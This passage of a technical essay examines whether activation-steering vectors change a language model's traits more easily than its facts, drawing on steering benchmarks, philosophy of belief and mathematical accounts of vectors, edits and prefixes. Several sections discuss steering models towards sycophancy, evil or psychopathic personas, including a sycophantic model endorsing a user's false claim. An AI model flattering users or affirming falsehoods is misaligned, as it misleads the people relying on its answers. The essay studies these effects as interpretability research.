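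The damage varied greatly between models. Steering towards a trait changed the average mark by 0.172 for Qwen3-4B but by only 0.021 for the larger Qwen3-32B. The humour vector lowered Qwen3-4B's mark by 0.420, and the evil vector lowered gpt-oss-20b's by 0.443. Wu and Henriksson used the same strength setting throughout and didn't rescale the vectors, so some models may simply have been steered more strongly. The damage included invented evidence and contradictions as well as changes in tone.

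Steering harmed science answers less than English ones. In Qwen3-4B the average change was 0.070 for science and 0.261 for English, and in Qwen3-32B it was 0.010 and 0.105. This is only weak evidence that changing a model's personality leaves its recall of facts intact, because the prompt contained the marking rubric and any source text, and the models could take much of the content from there. English questions also leave more room for choice, because a student must select evidence and build an argument.

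Steering Qwen3-4B away from hallucination and towards being "factual" also lowered its scores. The vector came from answers that followed instructions to be factual. It captured some feature of those answers, but adding it did not increase the model's knowledge.

A second experiment by Wu and Henriksson complicates the finding on risk-taking. They had the steered models mark other answers, which requires a decision rather than a self-description. Models steered towards evil or rudeness marked more harshly, and those steered towards goodness or optimism marked more generously. The largest shift in marks was 0.233, in gpt-oss-20b, while the shifts in the two Qwen models never exceeded 0.030. Trait vectors can therefore influence some decisions in some models, although this experiment compared the steered models only with an unsteered one, not with models steered by random vectors.

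### Concepts and better vectors

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested targets that are neither traits nor facts. They chose 500 concepts that a text might contain, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and steered two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, towards each one. The model had to follow an unrelated instruction while working the concept into its answer. A judge gave 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

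score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that mentions the bridge in every line but ignores the instruction therefore scores nothing.

| Method | Detecting the concept (1 is perfect) | Steering towards it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | not tested | 0.741 |
| Vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
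| Mean-difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A linear probe is a direction trained to classify text, much as Frising and Balcells's regression is trained to predict a score. The probe detected concepts about as well as any other method but steered far worse than most. Mean-difference vectors, the type Bas and Novak used, also steered badly. Such vectors can therefore give poor results even for targets that, unlike public figures, don't require knowledge.

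Later methods closed most of the gap with prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* trains its imitations of prompting to match either the activations that a successful prompt causes or the answers it produces. The strongest version acts at every layer and computes a separate strength for each token. These are its scores on the same benchmark, next to those of the older methods, for one of the two layers that Wu and colleagues tested in each model:

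| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Best constant trained vector, one layer | 0.504 | 0.903 |
| Trained, all layers, strength set for each token | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The middle rows are the most relevant to the dispute about steering. In the 9-billion-parameter model, a constant vector at a single layer scored nearly three times as high as the mean-difference vector, though both were simply added. The strongest version beat prompting in both models, but it made the smaller model's answers less relevant.

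*Steer Like the LLM* also covers three persona traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) in Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bas and Novak steered. The researchers adjusted the strength of each method until the answers scored 80 out of 100 for coherence. Among the methods that act at a single layer, mean-difference vectors scored 49.8 for trait expression, the best constant trained vectors scored 89.0, and trained vectors with a separate strength for each token scored 98.8. Constant vectors trained for every layer scored 98.9. At the higher coherence of prompted answers, the mean-difference score fell to 30.2, while vectors trained for every layer with a separate strength for each token scored 96.4 and prompting scored 95.7.

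### The target or the vector?

In these comparisons, vector quality predicts success better than whether the target is a trait. A better vector nearly doubled the score with the traits, model and coherence of the text held constant. Bas and Novak found a gap of almost 38 points between steering and prompting for public figures. Mean-difference vectors left a larger gap for these three traits when the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text.

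How well steering works still depends on the target. Braun made vectors from seven kinds of prompts and found that they pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one kind also tended to be easy with the others. All of these were mean-difference vectors, so trained vectors might have made some of the hard behaviours easier to steer. Braun's datasets all concern behaviour and personality, yet some were hard to steer, so the division between easy and hard targets does not match the one between traits and knowledge.

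The clearest sign of a limit on the content steering can add comes from IFEval, the benchmark of detailed instructions on which prompting still did better than steering. Some of its instructions include a value, such as the number of sections an answer should have. *Steer Like the LLM* trains one intervention for each type of instruction, so it uses the same intervention to ask for two sections or three, and the intervention doesn't specify the number. On all the instructions, the all-layer version trained on prompted answers beat prompting in one of four models. Without the instructions that need a value, it beat prompting in three.

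That limit comes from using one intervention for many values, and a vector made for a single value might not have it. To show that facts are harder to steer than traits, researchers would have to make vectors for particular facts as carefully as they make trait vectors, then compare the two when the model's output is equally coherent. Existing studies give good evidence that vectors can shift many traits, at least in what a model writes, but no comparable evidence that vectors cannot convey facts.

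## Are "dispositional" and "propositional" opposites?

In philosophy, "dispositional" and "propositional" are not opposites. A belief is an attitude to a proposition, and on one well-known view it is also a set of dispositions. On that view, a vector that gave a model a new belief would also change its dispositions. Bas and Novak's phrase makes more sense as a mixture of three contrasts: how a model says something versus what it says, information the model has versus information it lacks, and changes to all its output versus changes tied to one person or thing.

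### What the words mean

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most philosophers treat belief as a propositional attitude, meaning a stance towards a proposition. One person may believe that it will rain while another hopes or doubts that it will.

A state can be both dispositional and propositional, because "propositional" describes what the state is about and "dispositional" describes a way of having a property. A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions. For example, salt is disposed to dissolve in water even while it is dry.

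In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle gave the example of someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin. That person readily says so, objects when others deny it, draws conclusions from it and skates warily. On Ryle's account, the belief is a tendency to do things like these.

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, lists tendencies that go with believing there is beer in the fridge, such as saying so when asked, looking there when thirsty, feeling surprised to find none, and concluding that there is beer in the house. No single tendency is essential, since a stingy host may believe there is beer but not say so. People have the belief to the extent they fit the overall pattern. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel calls beliefs "structurally like personality traits" and compares them with extraversion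 and narcissism. Bas and Novak steered a model towards both traits. If Schwitzgebel is right, believing that Marie Curie discovered radium is a pattern of tendencies, just as narcissism is.

Most philosophers of mind prefer a rival view, representationalism. It holds that a belief requires a stored representation of the proposition, which the believer can use in reasoning and action. But representationalists can also call beliefs dispositional. Someone who believes plaid ties are hideous has that belief all day, but it is "occurrent", or active, only when it comes to mind, and dispositional the rest of the time.

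Chalmers (2025) applies this distinction to neural networks in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. In these terms, "dispositional modulator" is an odd name for steering, which changes the activations, not the weights. Llama very likely had dispositional knowledge of Curie, and the vector did not make it occurrent.

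"Dispositional" already had a loose meaning in writing about steering. In 2024, one writer called the targets of steering vectors "dispositional traits" and admitted to stretching a psychological term. The writer's list of desirable traits included a group headed "core beliefs".

### Knowing how and knowing that

The closest parallel in philosophy to Bas and Novak's distinction is Ryle's contrast between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true. On the usual reading of Ryle, as Stanley and Williamson (2001) describe it in *Knowing How*, knowing how is an ability, which is a complex of dispositions, while knowing that is a relation between a thinker and a true proposition.

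This contrast does not straightforwardly support the claim about steering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes Ryle's remark that "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated." A friend can tell you in a second that Turin is in Italy, but you need practice to learn to swim. If steering worked like teaching, it would be easy to add facts and hard to add new behaviors, the reverse of what Bas and Novak propose. Prompting fits Ryle's remark better, since one sentence in a prompt can supply a fact.

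Philosophers also disagree about whether the two kinds of knowledge are separate. Stanley and Williamson argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Critics reply with the case of a beginner whose instructor points at a swimmer and says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows a truth about how to swim, but still can't swim. Defenders answer that knowing how to swim requires grasping the same truth in a practical way. Whichever side is right, the example applies to acting too, since someone who has memorised Curie's biography may still play her badly.

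In *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), Julia Tanney warns against treating Ryle's phrases "knowing how" and "knowing that" as names for two types of knowledge. Ryle used them in a technical sense, to attack the idea that all intelligent action requires thinking of truths first. In ordinary speech they often mean the same thing. Tanney gives the example of a puppy who knows how to sit on command and knows that he should sit on command. Nobody would say he has two kinds of knowledge.

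### When does a model have a belief?

Chalmers argues that finding a concept in a model doesn't show that the model represents a proposition. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or not to kill them. Even a complete proposition could be represented as a goal, a belief or a supposition. The same applies to steering. A vector for the Golden Gate Bridge makes a model talk about the bridge, but it doesn't give the model any information about it.

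Philosophers commonly work out what an internal state represents by looking at what it correlates with and how the system uses it. Chalmers describes an experiment that examined both in a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes to read the positions of the pieces from the network's activations. When they changed the activations for a square from "black" to "white", the network chose moves that better suited a white piece there. Changing activations can therefore change which proposition a network acts on. But the network could already represent black and white pieces on that square, so the experiment did not give it a new concept.

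How a system uses a supposed belief also shows how far the belief extends. In another experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". It had learned more than a single sentence, but it did not make every connection that a person who believed the tower was in Rome would make.

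Schwitzgebel turns this idea of a wider pattern into a test for language models. He writes "belief*", with an asterisk, to set aside whether the model is conscious. A model has a belief* that P if it:

- consistently says P when asked;
- often brings P up when it is relevant;
- rarely denies P or claims not to know;
- usually draws simple conclusions from P when they matter;
- keeps doing all this unless it receives new evidence.

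In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed this sort of test when Schwitzgebel asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt.

Suppose a vector is meant to inject the proposition that this morning's door code is 4071. To pass Schwitzgebel's test, the steered model should give the code when asked, say that it starts with 4, include it in directions for a visitor, and correct someone who thinks it is 1234. Each of these is a disposition, so a vector that injected the proposition would also be a dispositional modulator.

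Testing the whole pattern also helps to distinguish belief from eagerness to please, because people with the same belief can act differently when they want different things. A sycophantic model that names Sydney as Australia's capital under pressure from one user may say Canberra to the next. A model that had acquired the false belief would say Sydney to both.

Sycophancy may involve propositions. Chalmers discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic. He thinks the feature looks more like a behavioural disposition or character trait than a concept, since a model could flatter people without having the concept of sycophancy. But he allows that the model might have the explicit goal "I will be sycophantic", whose content is a proposition. A change in behaviour alone cannot show which of these a vector has strengthened.

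Philosophers can use these accounts without all agreeing that models have minds. Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat could have, such as the goal of reaching 70 degrees. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations but leave open whether they have robust dispositions to act. The dispositional side of a model's psychology may therefore be less certain than the representational side.

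### Three contrasts in one claim

Bas and Novak write that personality traits change "how" a model speaks, while public figures depend on facts, which is a contrast between manner and content.

The phrase "external knowledge" also blurs the difference between information the model has and information it lacks. Curie's biography concerns the outside world, but a model that learned it in training already has that information. A fact from after training concerns the outside world and is also missing from the model.

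The main example, Curie's discovery of radium, adds a contrast between general and specific. Unlike a tone, a fact must be bound to a particular subject, so a model that also credited Einstein with the discovery would not have learned the fact.

The contrasts can come apart, as these four targets show:

| Target | Manner or content? | Does the model have what it needs? | All output or one entity? |
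|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Both | Yes | All output |
| A pirate's speech | Mostly manner | Yes | All output |
| Marie Curie's biography | Content | Very likely, for the main facts | One person |
| A fact from after training | Content | No | Usually one entity |

Sycophancy is the standard example of a disposition, but it changes the content of a model's answer whenever the model endorses a user's false claim. Talking like a pirate is closer to a pure change of style. Bas and Novak count pirate vocabulary as external knowledge, but Llama learned those words in training, just as it learned the words that anxious people use. Pirate speech resembles a personality trait on all three contrasts, so they cannot explain why archetypes scored so much lower than personality traits.

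Recalling Curie's biography is also different from playing her. A model playing Curie speaks as her in every answer, so constant steering could suit the role. But if a user asks it to compare Curie with Einstein, it has to assign the birth year 1867 to her and 1879 to him.

Bas and Novak's main comparison, between personality traits and public figures, changes two things at once. Public figures need more specific content, and that content concerns one person. Either difference could explain public figures' lower score.

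Researchers could separate the contrasts by choosing less familiar targets. For example, they could try to make a model flatter one named politician and nobody else. That concerns manner and uses only what the model already has, but it ties the change to one person. They could also try to make the model end every sentence with an invented word, "florb". That concerns manner and applies to all output, but the word is new. If vectors could produce "florb" but could not confine flattery to one politician, the main difficulty would be tying a change to one entity rather than adding something new.

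### Are the terms still useful?

The best case for keeping the original pair is that the three contrasts usually coincide in practice. Developers who want to change a model's personality usually want a familiar manner in every answer. Those who want to add a fact usually want specific content that the model lacks about one thing. Using a vector for the tone and a prompt for the facts is a reasonable starting point for both. This is close to Bas and Novak's advice that steering suits "mood regulation" but is unreliable for factual or identity-based constraints.

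Another argument for it starts from Ryle's observation that people can partly know how to do something, but do not speak of partly knowing a fact. Steering strength can be raised or lowered gradually, which suits things that come in degrees. It can make a model slightly warmer, for example, but there is no useful halfway point between two door codes. The argument is limited because confidence in a fact also comes in degrees. A vector might make a model more or less sure of a date without having to supply the date.

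The two terms are more likely to mislead when developers use them to judge safety. Someone who assumes that a "dispositional" vector doesn't affect the model's factual claims might not check them, even though a sycophancy vector can change which claims the model endorses.

The three contrasts also determine what an experiment can show. A vector that brings out a skill or fact the model already has changes the content of the answers but doesn't supply missing information. The same limit applies to making a model play a famous person, which also requires the model to keep to one identity. Experiments that make a model accept or deny a statement test content more directly, because the model can already understand the statement and the vector only has to change whether the model accepts it.

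To test whether a vector can supply missing information, researchers need material the model could not have learned, such as random strings or facts about invented people. Adding the vector only at the tokens of a name tests whether a change stays with one entity. Teaching a model several facts about different invented people tests both, because the model must produce the new facts and match each one to the right person.

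## Why might adding a vector shift tendencies more easily than facts?

Constant steering is better suited to tendencies than to facts because a tendency should show in every answer, while a fact should affect only answers about its subject. Steering may also work only if the model already represents the target, and a model is more likely to represent cynicism than this morning's door code. Both obstacles have exceptions. Vectors added at chosen tokens can change which person a fact belongs to, and some trained vectors have effects that should be impossible under simple accounts of steering.

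### Steering as a change in the starting odds

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as if it assigned probabilities to concepts, such as a psychopathic persona, and uses Bayes' rule to describe how these probabilities change. The rule is simplest when written with odds, which are the probability that a concept applies divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by a number that measures how strongly the evidence favours the concept. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition.

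In this account, examples in the prompt provide evidence, and steering changes the starting odds:

log odds of the concept = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- m is the steering strength, and a is the amount that each unit of strength adds to the log odds.
- b is the log odds with no steering and no examples.
- N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt.
- γ sets how much the examples count, and α sets how quickly extra examples lose their value. (This α is not the steering strength.)

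The term a·m follows from the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose the log odds of a concept equal d·h plus a constant, where h is the activation vector and d is the concept's direction. Steering with strength m adds m·d to h, which adds m(d·d) to the log odds, so a is the squared length of d. If d = (0.5, 2), raising m by 1 adds 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 to the log odds, whatever h was. Real steering vectors only approximate d, so the researchers estimated a from data.

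They tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They used five datasets, each with 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The datasets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona would answer yes to half of the statements and no to the rest, so a model that said yes more often would not appear to have adopted it. The researchers put up to 128 answered questions in the prompt, added a mean-difference vector at various strengths, and recorded the probability of the answer that matched the persona.

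For each dataset, they fitted a, b, γ and α to the average results at some strengths and predicted the results at the others. Across the five datasets, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples the model needed before the persona became more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

Steering and examples can therefore substitute for each other. If a = 2, b = −6, γ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the log odds reach zero (a probability of 50%) at 100 examples without steering, about 44 at a steering strength of 1, and about 11 at a strength of 2.

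The fit is impressive, but it describes averages over many two-choice questions, and the held-out data tested new steering strengths, not new kinds of concept. The formula held only over a limited range, from −3 to 3 for the first three personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

### Likely and unlikely concepts

The same steering shift can have very different effects depending on how probable a concept already is. Suppose steering adds 4 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 55. A concept with a probability of 2% rises to about 53%, while one with a probability of one in a billion rises only to about 5 in 100 million. Raising the second concept to 50% would take a shift of about 21, and the text might well become incoherent first.

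This gives traits an advantage, since a model's training data contains a lot of flattery and gloom. But the formula distinguishes concepts by how likely they already are, whether they are tendencies or facts. If a model under pressure from a user still gives "Canberra" a probability of 40%, a shift of 4 in log-odds raises it to 97%. An odd habit, such as ending every sentence with "florb", starts with a probability near zero, so the same shift could leave it unlikely. Bigelow and colleagues also found similar results for a task unrelated to personality, in which examples taught the model to use "positive", "neutral" and "negative" with their meanings switched around.

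They suggest that a stricter limit might explain the failures in some models. If a model doesn't represent a concept, they write, "no amount of steering will change its belief in that concept". In the formula, there would be no direction d to push along, so a would be zero. They did not test this, because they chose behaviours they expected the model to adopt after enough examples.

It is also unclear what counts as representing a concept. A model represents digits and door codes, but it has no stored link between this morning's code and 4071. The main difficulty is finding a direction that favours 4071 when the model is asked for this morning's code, without making it write those digits everywhere. Low starting odds are a smaller problem. If the model assigns equal probability to all 10,000 four-digit codes, raising the log-odds of 4071 by about 9 would bring its probability to 50%.

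A prompt that states the code supplies the connection the model lacks, so the limit also can't mean that a model must have represented the whole fact before training ended.

### A fact needs a condition

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and a feed-forward block, which processes each token position separately. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research that describes these blocks as memories. One set of weights, called keys, detects patterns in the text, and another set, called values, holds what the block adds when it detects them.

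Suppose the key for Marie Curie is (1, 0) and the key for Alan Turing is (0, 1). The block's output also has two coordinates, and increasing the first makes the model more likely to mention radium. To store the fact that Curie discovered radium, an engineer wants the block to add v = (2, 0) when the text is about her.

Constant steering adds v every time, so it also credits Turing with radium. A change to the weights can avoid this. Write W for the block's weight matrix, x for its input and k for Curie's key. The engineer replaces W with

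W′ = W + vkᵀ

where vkᵀ is the matrix made by multiplying each number in v by each number in k. Here its top row is (2, 0) and its bottom row is (0, 0). Mathematicians call this a rank-one change because it responds to only one input direction and adds only one output direction. The block's output becomes

W′x = Wx + (k·x)v

For Curie, k·x = 1, so the block adds all of v. For Turing, k·x = 0, so it adds nothing.

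| Input | Added by constant steering | Added by the rank-one change |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Alan Turing (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Pierre Curie (0.8, 0.6) | (2, 0) | (1.6, 0) |

In the last row, a change meant for Marie Curie also partly affects her husband, probably because similar people have overlapping keys. Even so, engineers use rank-one changes to edit particular facts.

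The formula for W′x also shows that a rank-one change is equivalent to steering with a strength, k·x, that depends on the input. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often got stuck in repetitive loops when solving maths problems. Zhi Wang, Brandon Hsu and colleagues show in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (2026) that this edit is equivalent to pushing the activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on those activations.

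If k·x is nearly the same for every input, the rank-one change becomes constant steering. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports such a case in the same Qwen model. Retraining between 140 and 139,750 of the model's weights raised its accuracy on 500 maths problems from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%, with answers limited to 4,096 tokens. Training concentrated the changes on coordinates that hardly vary across inputs. Adding three constant vectors to the original model worked as well as an edit confined to those coordinates. A constant vector works here because avoiding loops helps with every problem.

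### Neurons as gated vectors

Each neuron in the feed-forward block computes one number, its activation, from the current input, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons' vectors steer a model about as well as trained methods do.

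A model's own recall of facts therefore involves adding vectors, but the neurons' activations determine when and how strongly it adds them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), also by Shone and Dunlap, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its vector represents the name and contains neither fact. Adding this vector to every token would make the model output "John" more often, but would not give it any knowledge about passwords or the Bible.

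Each neuron also usually contributes only part of a fact. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent related concepts. Most neurons seem to matter little at any given moment. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time Qwen3.6-35B-A3B processed text, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. So recalling a fact seems to depend on activating the right small set of neurons, while a constant vector adds the same values every time.

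A constant vector can still have a conditional effect in later layers, because neurons there respond to the sum of the vector and the model's own activations. Suppose a later neuron activates only when its input exceeds 1.5, and the steering vector and a mention of Curie each add 1 to that input. Neither is enough alone, so even if an engineer adds the vector everywhere, the neuron activates only when the text mentions Curie. Researchers have trained constant vectors that produce conditional behaviour, so the table above describes only what a vector does at the layer where an engineer adds it, not all its effects on the output.

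### Thought vectors and thought matrices

Trying to replace a prompt with a vector also shows what a vector leaves out. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) compares the output of a model's attention heads at each token with and without an instruction in the prompt. In earlier work, Dherin and colleagues proved that, in a standard transformer block, changes computed separately for each token can reproduce the instruction's effect exactly. But finding those changes requires running the model with the instruction, so they can't replace it in practice.

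Mazzawi and colleagues therefore look for one change that works for all tokens. The single vector with the smallest total squared error is the average, which they call a thought vector:

δ = (1/n) Σ δᵢ

This is a mean-difference vector, with the instruction present in one set of examples and absent from the other. Their thought matrix, M, instead lets the change depend on the input. They choose it to minimise

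Σ |Maᵢ − Wδᵢ|²

where aᵢ is the attention output without the instruction and W is the first weight matrix of the feed-forward block.

Suppose a prompt says that Curie discovered radium and Turing worked on computing. Curie is represented by (1, 0) and needs a change of (2, 0), while Turing is represented by (0, 1) and needs a change of (0, 2). Adding the average change, (1, 1), moves each person halfway towards both subjects. If W leaves its input unchanged, the thought matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) and gives each person the right change. If the prompt instead asks for a cheerful tone and both people need a change of (1, 1), the average is right for both, so the matrix has no advantage.

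A fixed vector therefore works best when the change a prompt makes is similar for every token. This fits Braun's finding that steering is more reliable when the differences between pairs of examples point the same way. It is also a clearer reason to expect trouble with facts than the distinction between "internal traits" and "external knowledge". A trait that appears differently in each context could also be hard to steer.

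Mazzawi and colleagues tested whether their method could store new information by giving Gemma 3 1B invented dictionaries of keys and values, then transferring the prompt's effect into the model's weights. Without the dictionary in the prompt, the model scored 100% for dictionaries of up to four entries, 99% for eight, 98% for 16 and 91% for 32. The model had gained new information but could not use it as flexibly as someone who knew it, because accuracy fell sharply when a question used a different template from the one used to compute the weight change.

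The experiment changed weights, so it is not an example of steering. It also doesn't prove that the matrix was necessary, because Mazzawi and colleagues report no results for the vector alone. Their results were worse for facts the model already knew than for new ones, although the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. When they transferred an instruction to name the capitals of countries, the model scored 47.6%, compared with 79.0% when the instruction was in the prompt.

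### Changing who a fact is about

Adding a vector only at chosen tokens is another way to supply the missing condition. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how models keep track of facts in a prompt. In a typical prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. To answer, it has to bind Alice to France and Bob to Thailand.

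They found that the model attaches matching labels to each person and country. The label is itself a vector, which the model adds to the representation of the word:

representation of a country = vector for the country + vector for its label

Names have labels too. If Alice and France both have label 0, and Bob and Thailand both have label 1, the model answers a question about Alice by finding the country with label 0.

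To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over many prompts, then added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second. In LLaMA 30B, accuracy on the original facts fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second, as it would if the two people had exchanged cities. Swapping the labels on the names instead had almost the same effect. Swapping both sets of labels made the pairs match again, and accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. Random vectors had almost no effect.

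Averaged vectors can therefore change which proposition a model acts on. In a related experiment, Feng and Steinhardt used a prompt that linked two people to different countries. They replaced the activations at one country's name with those of another country from a different prompt. The model then gave the new country's capital when asked about that person, and still answered correctly about the other person.

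These experiments recombined facts and concepts that the model already had, and most of the facts were in its prompt. Feng and Steinhardt note that a model must bind such facts in its activations, whereas it recalls facts from training through its weights. Success with Alice and Bob therefore does not show that the same vectors could change what a model recalls about Curie. Feng and Steinhardt found the binding labels in every sufficiently large model of two families, but one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) later found that binding is causally affected by a part of the activation space that mainly encodes the order of people and attributes in the text.

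### Limits on learned prefixes

Some of the clearest mathematical limits concern a related method, learned prefixes, in which an engineer places a few trained vectors before the prompt without changing the model's weights. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) introduced one version, where the vectors influence later tokens through the model's attention heads.

In 2023, Petrov, Torr and Bibi analysed what such a prefix can do to an attention head. A head's output is an average of information from earlier tokens, weighted by how much attention each receives. If the prefix takes a share s of the attention, with sⱼ going to prefix vector j, the output changes from o to

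o′ = (1 − s)o + Σ sⱼvⱼ

where vⱼ is the information from prefix vector j. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to another. If the prefix takes half, the words get 30% and 20%. The first still receives one and a half times as much as the second, so the prefix has shrunk the original output and added something to it, but has not changed which words matter most. In experiments, Petrov and colleagues found that prefixes could bring out skills that a model already had but could not teach it new ones.

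In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by treating prefixes as evidence. They trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0% to 100%. They then tried to adapt the networks to new tasks.

When every sequence came from a coin that landed heads 20% of the time, a prefix of six trained vectors gave the best possible predictions and beat every prefix of six real coin flips. But when half the sequences came from a 20% coin and half from an 80% coin, no trained prefix gave the best possible predictions, even when it was lengthened to 25 vectors. Retraining the weights did.

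Bayes' rule explains the failure. Evidence for the 20% coin counts against the 80% coin, and an even mix of heads and tails suggests a 50% coin, which never occurs in this task. So no sequence of flips can make a network predict as if the coin must be one of the two but could be either. Genewein and colleagues also argue that a prefix may fail when a task requires behaviour substantially different from anything in training.

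### How far those limits apply

The result on attention applies to one layer at a time. In a deep model, what the prefix adds in one layer changes what the next layer receives, and therefore where its heads attend. Wang and colleagues measured attention in large models and found that prefixes changed it significantly. They attribute the method's poor results to the prefix and the prompt competing for attention, so that making either one longer weakens the other's influence. Their alternative takes the prefix out of this competition and adds the output of a trained matrix, which depends on the current token. It scored an average of 29.4 percentage points higher than ordinary prefixes across six tests with few training examples.

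Genewein and colleagues also found that trained prefixes could do more than Bayes' rule would suggest. A six-vector prefix made a transformer with random weights predict coin flips almost as well as possible, although its predictions quickly got worse on sequences longer than those used to train the prefix. The network had no learned knowledge for the prefix to bring out, so the prefix instead used computations that happened to be available in the random weights.

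The limits on new skills also don't rule out new facts, because a trained prefix could consist of exactly the vectors for the tokens of "The door code is 4071".

The result about attention doesn't carry over to steering even within one layer. An attention head scores each earlier token j by multiplying a query q, from the current position, by a key kⱼ from that token. Suppose an engineer adds a constant vector just before the layer, which shifts every query by u and every key by w. Leaving aside normalisation and the encoding of word order, the new score is

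(q + u)·(kⱼ + w) = q·kⱼ + u·kⱼ + (q + u)·w

The last term is the same for every earlier token, so it doesn't affect how the head divides its attention among them. The term u·kⱼ differs between tokens, so the head may attend most to a different token. A single steering vector can therefore change how attention is divided among earlier tokens within one layer, which a prefix cannot do.

Genewein and colleagues' argument about coins does not apply directly either, because a steering vector need not correspond to any possible evidence. But steering also leaves the weights frozen, so a vector can influence the output only through computations that the later layers can perform. The experiment with random weights shows that those computations are hard to predict.

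Prefixes also have advantages over constant steering because they contain several vectors, and attention lets each token take a different amount from each. In a text prefix, this can keep Curie's facts separate from Turing's. With one constant vector, that separation has to come from how later layers respond to the vector.

### One vector, four tasks

The Bayesian formula assumes that a stronger push in one direction produces more of the same behaviour. But Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of these tasks is to write with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated third task when added together.

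These results contradict the idea that a vector's direction represents one concept and its length the concept's intensity. They do not necessarily contradict the idea that steering changes log odds steadily, because several behaviours may compete. Suppose a model performs whichever behaviour has the highest score. At steering strength m, its usual behaviour scores 0, task A scores 10m − 5 and task B scores 20m − 20. The model then behaves as usual at a strength of 0, performs A at 1 and performs B at 2, even though both task scores rise linearly. This explanation works only if the model cannot perform both tasks at once, since otherwise it should still perform A at a strength of 2.

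One objection is that vectors found by gradient descent are unnatural and reveal little about how a model represents concepts. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd too and that trained vectors steer better, but accepts that some directions may really be linear. The Bayesian formula could therefore still describe mean-difference vectors for personas well within a moderate range of strengths, without limiting what other vectors can do.

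Hewitt's experiments weaken one reason for thinking a vector can't add a fact, though they did not test whether it can. If making a vector longer can cause later layers to carry out a different task, those layers may also respond differently to the same vector when the text is about Curie instead of Turing.

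## Can steering bring out skills and knowledge that a model has but does not use?

Steering can bring out skills and knowledge that a model has but does not use. On some tests, steering vectors have raised language models' maths scores almost as much as retraining all the weights. In one case, separate tests show that the model could solve many such problems without steering. Steering can also change which facts a model gives and whether it answers, but in the experiments described here, the facts came from the model's own weights.

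### Training vectors on maths problems

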